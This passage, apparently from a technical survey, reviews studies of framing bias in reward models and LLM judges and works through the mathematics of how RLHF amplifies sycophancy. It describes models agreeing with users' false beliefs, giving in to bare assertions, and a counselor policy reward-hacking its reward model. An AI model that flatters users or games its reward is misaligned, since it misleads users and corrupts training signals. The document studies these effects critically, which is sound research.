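Harry and colleagues described the user in much more detail. They scored GPT-4o's answers to 127 questions with three reward models. One of the seven conditions had no description of the user, and the other six each had a different psychological profile. Each profile was a long card covering the user's personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk.

The table shows how far scores moved from the condition with no profile, in standard deviations.

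| Reward model | Distressed and vulnerable user | Driven and assertive user | Range across all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues conclude that ArmoRM favors vulnerable users and Skywork penalizes them. They add that an assistant would learn to prioritize these users if trained with ArmoRM and to neglect them if trained with Skywork.

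The last column suggests that much of the effect may come simply from adding a long description, whatever it says. Each model's scores moved in the same direction for every profile, and Skywork's fell almost as much for a confident achiever as for someone in distress. In all three models, the shift for the distressed user was within 0.14 standard deviations of the average shift for the six profiles. An equally long card about something irrelevant, such as the specifications of the user's bicycle, would have tested whether length alone has this effect.

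Another problem with the claim about training is that each question had only one answer, so the experiment can show a shift in scores but not a change in how answers rank. If Skywork lowers the score of every reply to a distressed user by the same amount, best-of-N and GRPO work the same way as before, and an assistant wouldn't learn to neglect them.

When the prompt changes, one reward model fitted to people's choices can give higher scores while another gives lower ones, even if both rank every set of replies in the same order. So a difference in the direction of the change doesn't show that one of the models is wrong.

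A lower score may also be fair, because GPT-4o had not written for a distressed reader. This matters most for 50 of the 127 questions, which the researchers designed so that the right answer would depend on the user's psychology. One is whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back. A good answer for an anxious, cautious person may differ from one for someone comfortable with risk. Depending on the model, the profiles explained 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on these 50 questions and 3% to 23% on the other 77, which came from opinion surveys.

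A second answer could show whether a model uses the profile sensibly. Suppose answer *A* reassures the user and suggests a kind way to say no to the relatives, while answer *B* explains how to write a loan agreement. The scores below are invented.

| | Score of *A* | Score of *B* |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Distressed user | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A tester who scored only *B* would see its score fall by 1.4 and might conclude that the model is biased against distressed users. With both scores, the tester would see that the model now gives the higher score to the answer that suits those users better. The actual models may not behave like this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

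Harry and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent rewards may explain why chat models give similar answers to users with different profiles. Their evidence for this similarity comes from a separate test in which they told three chat models to answer as the person in the profile. This test measures how well the models play different characters, not whether they adapt their answers to different users, and it can't connect the models' behavior to the rewards used in training.

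### Steering scores towards a group's opinions

Developers might want a description of the user to affect the scores, for example so that a reward model reflects the views of a particular group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether this works. The study first measured whose opinions seven reward models reflect without any such description. It used survey questions with fixed answer choices, scored each choice as a reply, and turned the scores into percentages. For a question *q* and an answer *k*:

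$$P(k \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,k)}}{\sum_j e^{r(q,j)}}$$

The sum covers all the answer choices. Elle then compared these percentages with the share of people in each group who had chosen each answer. A level shift, which adds the same amount to every score, doesn't change the percentages. The method is therefore better for testing descriptions of users than scoring a single reply is.

On a set of American opinion surveys, the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. These groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The overall closeness of the match varied much more between models than between groups. On PRISM, the best model scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

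Some of these differences may reflect how far apart a model's scores are. Scores of 2 and 1 give percentages of 73 and 27, while scores of 4 and 2 give 88 and 12, though the order of the answers is the same. A model whose scores are close together gives nearly equal percentages, so it tends to resemble groups whose members disagree a lot. The ranking of groups may therefore partly reflect how divided each group is.

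Elle also found that the models sometimes favored stereotyped answers. One question was who probably planted a bomb, given that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. The right answer is that we can't tell, except in a version where the Christian has confessed. The stereotyped preferences varied from model to model, so a developer can't assume a result for one reward model will hold for another.

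Elle then used prompts to try to steer the models towards a target group's preferences, but found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases. As described earlier, a user's stated belief can pull a reward model towards a wrong answer, but a description of the user's group is a much less direct cue. A developer who writes "The user is a 70-year-old from rural Ohio" before a conversation shouldn't assume that the scores reflect what such people think.

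Even successful steering would score replies by the typical opinion of the user's group, which many of its members don't hold. For a factual question, it could also reward a popular mistake. A tester should therefore check whether a description moves the scores towards the group's views, and also whether it leaves the scores unchanged on questions where those views are irrelevant.

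## Testing language-model judges for effects of who is speaking

A reward model reads a conversation and returns a score. A language-model judge also reads a question that the developer writes about the conversation, and the wording of that question can affect the verdict. Developers use the verdicts either to label preference pairs for training a reward model or directly as rewards. Both approaches are called "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". If a judge favors a claim because of who made it, either approach can pass that bias on to the model being trained.

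An effect found in a prompted judge may not exist in a trained reward model, even if both started as the same language model. Training a reward model on preference pairs changes how it responds to conversations, and its input doesn't include a question such as "Is this speaker correct?" Developers therefore need to test the two separately.

### Judging a statement or a speaker

Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, gave judges the same questions and answers in two forms. In one form, the judge read a statement that the answer was correct and had to say whether that statement was true. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the judge had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct. One question asked how to help a friend after strangers posted the friend's private details online, and the answer was "Just block and ignore him." GPT-4o-mini rejected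 the statement that this answer was correct, but said that Speaker 2 was correct.

The researchers paired each question with a right and a wrong answer and measured the judge's accuracy on each. Their Dialogic Deference Score (DDS) is

$$\text{DDS} = \Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each Δ is the judge's accuracy on the speaker question minus its accuracy on the statement question, in percentage points. A positive score means that the judge agrees more with speakers than with bare statements, and a negative score means that it agrees less. The paper gives this example:

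| | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this statement correct?" | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| "Is this speaker correct?" | 75% | 65% | 70% |

The score is 15 − (−15) = +30, although average accuracy hasn't changed. The judge now outputs "yes" for 75% of right answers instead of 60%, and for 35% of wrong answers instead of 20%. Both rates rose by 15 points, half the score. In general, half the DDS is the average change in these two rates.

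Across ten domains, more than 3,000 items and five models, the absolute score averaged 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The share of "yes" verdicts therefore moved by about 8 points on average. In a January 2026 preprint of the study, which covered four models, Rabbani and colleagues give separate scores for nine question-answering benchmarks and for a set of disputes from Reddit.

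| Judge | DDS on the benchmarks | DDS on Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.5 | +31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +23.1 | +86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +29.9 | +68.6 |

GPT-4o's overall score was close to neutral, at −1.1, because its large positive score on Reddit disputes offset large negative scores elsewhere, including −53 on graduate-level science and −47 on mathematics. Developers should therefore test a judge on the kind of conversation it will grade.

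The Reddit items came from 280 posts in which people shared a conversation and asked whether they were overreacting. For each post, the researchers wrote two opposite verdicts, one that the other person in the conversation was overreacting and one that the other person was not. They showed the judge each verdict either as a bare statement or as the poster's view. Gemma's score of +86.4 means that attributing the verdicts to the poster raised its rate of "yes" answers by about 43 points, averaged over the two opposite verdicts.

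Rabbani and colleagues treated the verdict in the most popular Reddit comment as correct. That comment judged the poster, so they assumed that if the poster wasn't overreacting, the other person was. This assumption is weak because both people might have behaved reasonably, but it matters less for the DDS than for accuracy. The DDS adds up the changes in "yes" verdicts for both statements, so it is the same whichever statement is correct.

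However, the two questions may differ slightly in meaning. The statement version describes the reply as "the correct answer", whereas a speaker can be correct by giving one of several acceptable answers. For example, blocking a harasser is arguably reasonable advice but not the best. In a dispute, "Is Speaker 2 correct?" can also sound like a question about who is in the right. Some of the extra agreement may therefore be a sensible response to a weaker claim.

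The effect also depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. In the worked example, the gap in "yes" rates between right and wrong answers is 40 points under both questions, so on average both rates rise equally. Qwen's rates rose nearly equally across all ten domains, by 15.8 points for right answers and 18.0 for wrong ones. Comparing two replies under the same question would cancel much of such a shift, although on individual items a wrong answer may now tie with a right one. A filter that keeps every reply the judge approves would not cancel it. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers in the kept data would rise from 25% to 32% in the worked example.

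An earlier study by members of the same group found the opposite effect in one model. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) compared the two questions on 790 items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B agreed more with speakers. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less, and its accuracy on right answers fell from 31.3% to 25.7%. A smaller Llama model showed no significant change.

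### Claims from a person or an AI

Rabbani and colleagues tested whether the speaker's identity matters by changing the speaker labels while keeping the question and answer fixed. GPT-4o-mini's DDS on TruthfulQA was 28.0 with the labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity changed the score by at most about 5 points. Labeling the speaker who answered as "User" raised it by 1.5 points, while the label "LLM" lowered it by 16.2.

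The score was 17.7 points higher with the "User" label than with the "LLM" label, a difference of about 9 points in the share of "yes" verdicts. With the "LLM" label it was still about +12, so GPT-4o-mini agreed with an AI speaker more than with a bare statement, though less than with a person. The paper nevertheless describes the difference between the labels as a swing from deference to skepticism.

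This comparison is cleaner than the one between statements and speakers, because only the label changes. The researchers suggest that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with an AI. The judge may instead associate language models with more mistakes, and use the label as evidence when the answer is unclear. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one judge and one dataset.

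Source labels can also affect which of two texts a judge prefers. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and language models to compare the literary style of human-written and AI-written texts. Without labels, the models chose the AI-written text 49.4% of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI-written text was labelled as human-written, the models chose it 34.3 percentage points more often than when the labels were true. For people, the difference was 13.7 points.

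By contrast, source labels made little difference to the three judges that Nahar and colleagues tested. Those judges rated the logic of one comment at a time, and a label may affect such ratings less than it affects a choice between two similar pieces of prose.

### Remedies that overshoot

Rabbani and colleagues tried four ways of making Qwen-2.5-7B less deferential. They told the judge to be honest in one prompt and described the speakers as AI agents in another. They also trained the judge to give consistent verdicts under both questions, once with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

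| Remedy | Fall in DDS | Change in accuracy | Domains where it overshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to be honest | 23.4 | −0.4 | 3 |
| Speakers described as AI agents | 10.3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | +22.0 | 3 |
| DPO | 10.0 | +18.2 | 1 |

*Results on the nine benchmarks, in percentage points except for the last column.*

Overshooting means the score became negative, so the judge was now too reluctant to agree with speakers. The fine-tuned judges instead agreed with almost everything in the Reddit disputes, which weren't in their training data.

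The researchers applied each remedy only to the speaker question, then compared the results with the untreated judge's answers to the statement question. If a prompt made the judge answer "no" more often to both questions, the DDS would fall even though the judge still treated speakers and statements as differently as before. A developer would need to apply the remedy to both questions to check whether it had reduced the framing effect.

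### When one speaker becomes "Me"

People often ask a chatbot to judge an argument they took part in, and may paste in a transcript with their own messages marked "Me". Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested whether this label reduces the blame a language model assigns to that person. They used discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They either kept every username or replaced one with "Me", and left the messages otherwise unchanged.

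Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1-mini) answered three questions: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made a personal attack, and whose behavior was more problematic. The researchers also ran each test without the final message, which contained the attack. The table shows how often, on average, the four models detected the attack or named the person who made it.

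| Question | Final message | All usernames kept | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior was more problematic? | Shown | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made a personal attack? | Shown | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there a personal attack? | Shown | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

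Labeling the attacker "Me" lowered the share of verdicts that blamed the attacker by 8.2 percentage points when the attack was visible and only slightly more, 9.9 points, when it was hidden. The label still reduced blame from 67.7% to 57.7% when the model had detected a visible attack, so missed attacks don't fully explain the effect.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the attack visible, the label reduced blame by 19.6 points in Llama and 18.2 in Qwen, but by only 3.1 in Mistral and 2.1 in GPT-4.1-mini.

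A judge that blames the attacker more often when someone else is "Me" may simply be avoiding "Me" rather than judging better. If only two people are talking, avoiding "Me" means naming the attacker. When Farzi and colleagues hid the attack and asked who made it, the gain was 16.2 points in conversations between two people and only 1.1 points in those with six.

The paper also reports that once the attacker became "Me", 26.8% of verdicts that had blamed the attacker switched to someone else when the attack was visible, and 40.6% did when it was hidden. Some of these switches are probably noise, because the models sampled their answers at random. The label made no overall difference to verdicts on whether there had been an attack at all, but 17.1% of correct verdicts still became wrong when the final message was hidden.

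Farzi and colleagues conclude that the judges favor the narrator. But "Me" was also one of the possible answers, and a model that answers "Me" to "Who made a personal attack?" seems to be accusing itself. That could make it choose this answer less often even if it doesn't favor the narrator. The only question answered with "yes" or "no" was also the one that showed almost no effect. A test could separate the two explanations by keeping "Me" in the transcript but having the judge answer "the first speaker" or "the second speaker".

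*What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person accounts of similar social situations. Models adopted the narrator's view in 13 of 36 responses to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 to third-person ones. The difference of six responses is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

### A rebuttal from the user

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it sees two answers together or receives the second as an objection to the first. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model disagreed. In one condition, the first model saw both answers with their reasoning and judged which was better. In the other, its answer was already in the conversation, and the user replied with the other model's answer and reasoning.

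Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a rebuttal than when the two answers were compared side by side. Llama-3.3-70B adopted it 86% of the time after a rebuttal and 57% of the time in a side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 38% after a rebuttal and 46% side by side.

Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter rebuttals. The table shows how often the models adopted the other answer, averaged over all eight.

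| How the other answer arrived | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| User's rebuttal, with reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User's rebuttal, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every condition, so they weren't simply obeying the user. But the bare assertion in the last row changed their answers far more often than a full argument did. Part of the reason may be that "The answer should be C" can sound like an instruction to answer C. The formal rebuttals included a request to assess the new information alongside the earlier analysis, so the messages differed in more than tone.

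Average accuracy again reflects little of the change in the models' answers. The first answer was right in about half of the cases, and the other answer was right in the rest. A rough calculation from the table gives a final accuracy of 62% for the side-by-side comparison, 61% after a reasoned rebuttal and 59% after the bare assertion. The models changed their answers nearly twice as often after the assertion as in the comparison, but many of the extra changes were from right to wrong.

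*From Fact to Judgment* used an even barer rebuttal, telling judges that their previous answer was incorrect and asking them to reevaluate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on right answers fell from 60.2% to 5.9% with the statement question and from 75.1% to 25.4% with the speaker question. These falls look large partly because the researchers challenged only correct verdicts, so accuracy could not rise. The judge also had only two verdicts to choose from, and the rebuttal ruled one out. The results still fit Wu's finding that judges usually gave in when told the reply they had rejected was much better.

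A developer who doubts a verdict should therefore start a new conversation and show the judge both replies together, rather than argue with the judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can also rate text more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn.

### Whether models trust the user or the assistant

In a multi-turn conversation, the user and the assistant may contradict each other, and a judge has to decide whom to believe. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured which side 52 language models tend to follow. In a typical test, the user says that a chair is green, the assistant says that it is yellow, and the user then asks what color it is. Nothing in the conversation shows who is right, and the user and the assistant are equally often the last to name a color.

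The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where the two counts are the number of times the model repeats the user's claim and the assistant's claim. A score of 1 means that it always follows the user, and −1 that it always follows the assistant. GPT-4o gave the user's color in 93% of conversations and the assistant's in 7%, which is a score of about +0.86.

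Most models trained to follow instructions favored the user. Base models, which haven't had this training, were close to neutral, and so were models trained to reason at length before answering. Some newer models also had low average scores, but an average near zero doesn't always mean a model is neutral. GPT-5 scored about +0.71 on colors and −0.12 on a similar test with numbers.

Pan and colleagues then trained two instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on different kinds of data. Both models favored the user more after training on preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and less after training on worked solutions to reasoning problems. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so the increase doesn't depend on human annotators.

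The experiment links preference data to a trained model's behavior, which most studies of judges don't attempt. However, the researchers used DPO for the preference data and supervised fine-tuning for the reasoning data, so the training method could explain part of the difference. DPO also skips the reward model, so the results don't show whether a reward model fitted to the same pairs would favor the user's claims.

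The researchers read 100 reasoning traces from each of two reasoning models. In 88 traces from one and 65 from the other, the model simply looked for the most recent claim, whoever had made it. This rule gives a score near zero because each side speaks last equally often in the test, so the reasoning models' neutrality may have little to do with weighing evidence. In a real conversation, the rule would favor whichever side spoke last.

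The bias is also fairly easy to change. A few hundred steps of DPO on these artificial conversations shifted it towards the user or the assistant, depending on which answer the researchers marked as preferred. The shift carried over to longer debates about philosophy and public policy, while scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed.

These models were answering questions, not grading replies, so the study doesn't directly measure bias in judges. The bias might be weaker in judges because developers often paste the whole conversation into a single message, which turns the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's into ordinary text. Reward models usually read the conversation with its original markers, so they may be more susceptible than judges. One could test this by swapping which speaker makes each claim and checking whether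 the score gap between two fixed replies changes.

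## How a tilted reward changes the trained model

A reward model or judge that favors the user's side affects an assistant only when a developer uses its scores to select replies or train the assistant. Researchers have traced this process furthest when the frame is a belief the user states. They have measured how a stated belief affects people's choices, reward scores and assistants, though mostly with different data and models at each step.

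### Sycophancy in early assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it.

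Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

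Sharma and colleagues then optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. For comparison, they put an extra exchange before the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers, and scored the replies with the same reward model. Best-of-N then selected more truthful replies. A user who asks a factual question presumably wants the truth anyway, so the reward model should have scored truthful replies higher even without the extra exchange.

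### From biased labels to a reward gap

These mixed results don't show when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical answer. It considers a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divides the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one reply from each group, show how the groups should score relative to each other.

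For each mixed pair, let *P* be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing reply. The bias in the labels is the average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, *B* equals the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. If annotators choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time for every mixed pair, *B* is about 0.5.

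Counting how often agreeing replies win can give the wrong sign for the average difference in score between them and corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09 because the tenth reply's large deficit outweighs the small advantages of the other nine. Agreeing replies therefore score slightly lower on average.

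The reward model's gap can also have the wrong sign if people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The paper constructs a case with four replies in which the label bias is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. It also proves that the gap must be positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

### How optimisation amplifies the gap

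The analysis then takes the reward as fixed and asks what happens when a policy maximises it. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy it started from. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

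Here β is the optimisation strength. A higher β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the base policy to increase reward. The ideal solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each reply by *e* to the power β*r*, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At strength 1, optimisation multiplies the odds by *e*^0.5, about 1.65, which raises them to 0.71, a probability of 41%. At strength 4, the multiplier is *e*², about 7.4, and the probability rises to 76%.

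A reward gap of 0.5 in favour of agreement corresponds to annotators preferring agreement only 62% of the time. But optimisation keeps pushing the policy towards agreement, so it can end up agreeing with false beliefs more often than that.

Real label biases may be smaller. Sharma and colleagues found a 6% effect. If that means an even choice becomes 56 to 44, the reward gap is 0.24. At strength 4, that gap would still raise agreement from 30% to 53%.

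The effect also depends on the base policy. If it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.5 raises agreement to 1.6% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 4. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor whatever the starting point, so strong optimisation can still turn a rare error into an occasional one. The paper's conclusion that a confident base policy effectively removes the problem is therefore fair only for weak optimisation.

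With best-of-N, the size of the gap does not matter if every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one. Selection then returns a correction only when none of the *N* samples agrees with the user. With four samples, the chance of selecting an agreeing reply is 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76%, even if the gap is only 0.01. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so a small gap has less effect.

### When rare scores reverse the result

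Once scores vary within each group, the average gap no longer settles the outcome. What counts is whether agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards. If *A* is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 otherwise, the exact change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where both terms are calculated over the base policy's replies. When β is small, the sign depends only on the average scores. As β grows, the exponential gives more and more weight to the few highest-scoring replies.

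The paper uses a simple case to show that the direction can reverse. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1. Of the correcting replies, 95% score 0 and 5% are so good that they score 4. Corrections then average only 0.2, so the average gap favors agreement. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, weak optimisation makes matters worse and stronger optimisation fixes them:

| Optimisation strength | Rate of agreement |
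|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 2% |

Best-of-N sampling follows the same pattern. Agreement rises to 67% with four samples, then falls to 10% with 64 because a set that large usually contains one of the excellent corrections.

Conversely, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. Developers should therefore look at the highest-scoring replies in each group, as well as the averages, before deciding how hard to optimise.

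### What an agreement penalty would do

The same mathematics gives a correction. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original rate is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e* to the power β*r* over the base policy's agreeing replies, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 at every strength.

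| Penalty | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 21% | 5% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that this correction produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have reached, among all policies that don't raise agreement above its original rate. This is meant to keep whatever else the policy learned from the reward. But the corrected policy still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, as it did before training. A developer who wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty and loses this guarantee.

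The penalty requires a detector for agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Without the second, the policy would also lose reward for confirming that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Agreement can be hard to detect when a reply only hints at it or leaves out evidence against the user's belief, and optimisation may steer the policy towards endorsements that the detector misses.

The paper includes no training run with its penalty. It cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Their result supports the general approach but doesn't show that the minimal penalty preserves other abilities better than a cruder one.

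### Evidence from reward models and trained policies

The paper tested its predictions about amplification using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' evaluation set. In each prompt, the user either suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's previous one. A language model wrote 64 replies to each prompt under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored the replies. Those written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

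A separate policy then wrote new replies for best-of-N selection. As *N* increased, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This may help explain why optimizing against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

The same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the replies, so the match between the two results isn't surprising. The experiment mainly shows that rare extreme scores didn't often reverse the average gap in these models.

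Two features of the design make the 30–40% figure hard to interpret. The model that wrote the agreeing replies was instructed never to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. This may have made the replies more confident and encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style rather than for the agreement. The figure also comes only from prompts in which the user took a position. A reward model that can't tell which reply is correct might score the wrong one higher even if the user had offered no opinion.

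The researchers also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and found it more sycophantic afterward. Because they used existing checkpoints, they couldn't vary the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward while training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO. They used a language-model judge whose grading instructions either emphasized or played down a value such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with instructions that emphasized the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Changing a judge's instructions can therefore change how the trained model behaves, although asking for more empathy changes what the judge is supposed to reward as well as how the question is framed.

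The researchers had searched for values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. When they picked values at random, the effects went in both directions. The 2.95-point increase is therefore better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it would be with typical instructions.

They also found that a frame can have a larger effect without further training. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models. Comparisons of assistants before and after training should therefore use the same prompts, or a difference in context could look like an effect of training.

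### What several turns add

In all these examples, the policy writes one reply to a conversation it can't change, so a level shift has no effect on best-of-N or GRPO. That changes if training covers several turns, because the policy's early replies become part of the history a reward model uses to score its later ones.

To see why, split each score into a part that people's comparisons determine, *q*, and the arbitrary constant for that conversation, *c*:

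$$r(x_t, y_t) = q(x_t, y_t) + c(x_t)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the conversation up to turn *t* and *y*ₜ is the reply. Suppose the developer rewards the policy for its average score over the conversation. All the conversations in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so the constant at the first turn cancels. The constants at later turns don't, because the histories differ by then and include the policy's own replies.

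In the example of the yellowing tomato plant, reply *A*, which agrees that the plant needs water, and reply *B*, which suggests checking the soil, both score 1.0. The next reply scores 1.5 on average after *A*, which pleases the user, and 1.0 after *B*, which leaves the user doubtful.

| First reply | Its own score | Average next score | Average over both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (agrees) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
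| *B* (checks the soil) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Single-turn training would favor neither option, but training on the average over both turns favors *A*. If the policy initially chose each option half the time, the ideal solution at optimisation strength 4 would choose *A* 73% of the time.

The extra 0.5 gives the trained model an incentive to agree even if it is only a difference between the two constants. In that case, every possible second reply gains the same 0.5 after *A*, the ranking of second replies is correct in both histories, and no annotator ever preferred *A*.

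This is an inference from how the scores work, and no published experiment appears to test it directly. It can also be right to reward an early reply for what follows. If checking the soil led to better advice at the next turn, *B* should be rewarded for it. But when a reward model is trained only on comparisons between replies to the same history, there is no reliable way to tell whether a higher score after a different history reflects better advice or just higher scoring overall.

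Comparing whole conversations can help. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that turn-by-turn labels only compare replies that follow the same earlier conversation. They instead used preferences between complete conversations that began the same way. An annotator who compares the conversation that followed *A* with the one that followed *B* provides the missing information about how the two should score. The annotator might still be swayed by how pleased the user sounds, but the labels would at least include a comparison of the two.

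Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) gives each early reply credit for how the conversation ends. It estimates the chance that a conversation continuing from that reply would beat one the policy wrote from the beginning. In the test, one model played a teacher and another played a student. With a three-billion-parameter teacher, Google's Gemini Ultra rated conversations from the best version of MTPO above those from single-turn training 95% of the time. A simpler multi-turn method, which maximised the score of a Bradley-Terry reward model for whole conversations, beat single-turn training 82% of the time. With a smaller teacher, the figures were 72% and 55%. Language models played both parts and supplied the labels, so the results don't show what human annotators would prefer.

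In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the tomato example. They trained a model to act as a counselor, with another language model playing the patient. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored up to four of the counselor's replies, each in the context of the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for the whole conversation. This reward kept rising during training, but performance on MindEval, an outside benchmark for mental health conversations, improved at first and then declined.

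Training on single replies had produced the same pattern, and the policy had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. The researchers thought a reward model might start to penalize such habits once they appeared repeatedly in the history it was given. In the multi-turn run, however, the policy learned some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once.

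This set-up meets the conditions for a level shift to become an incentive, but the rising score could come entirely from habits within each reply. To distinguish these explanations, one could score several fixed replies after histories that the policy wrote early and late in training, using replies that make equal sense in both. If all the scores rose by the same amount after the later histories, the policy would have moved the conversation into contexts where the reward model scores replies higher in general.

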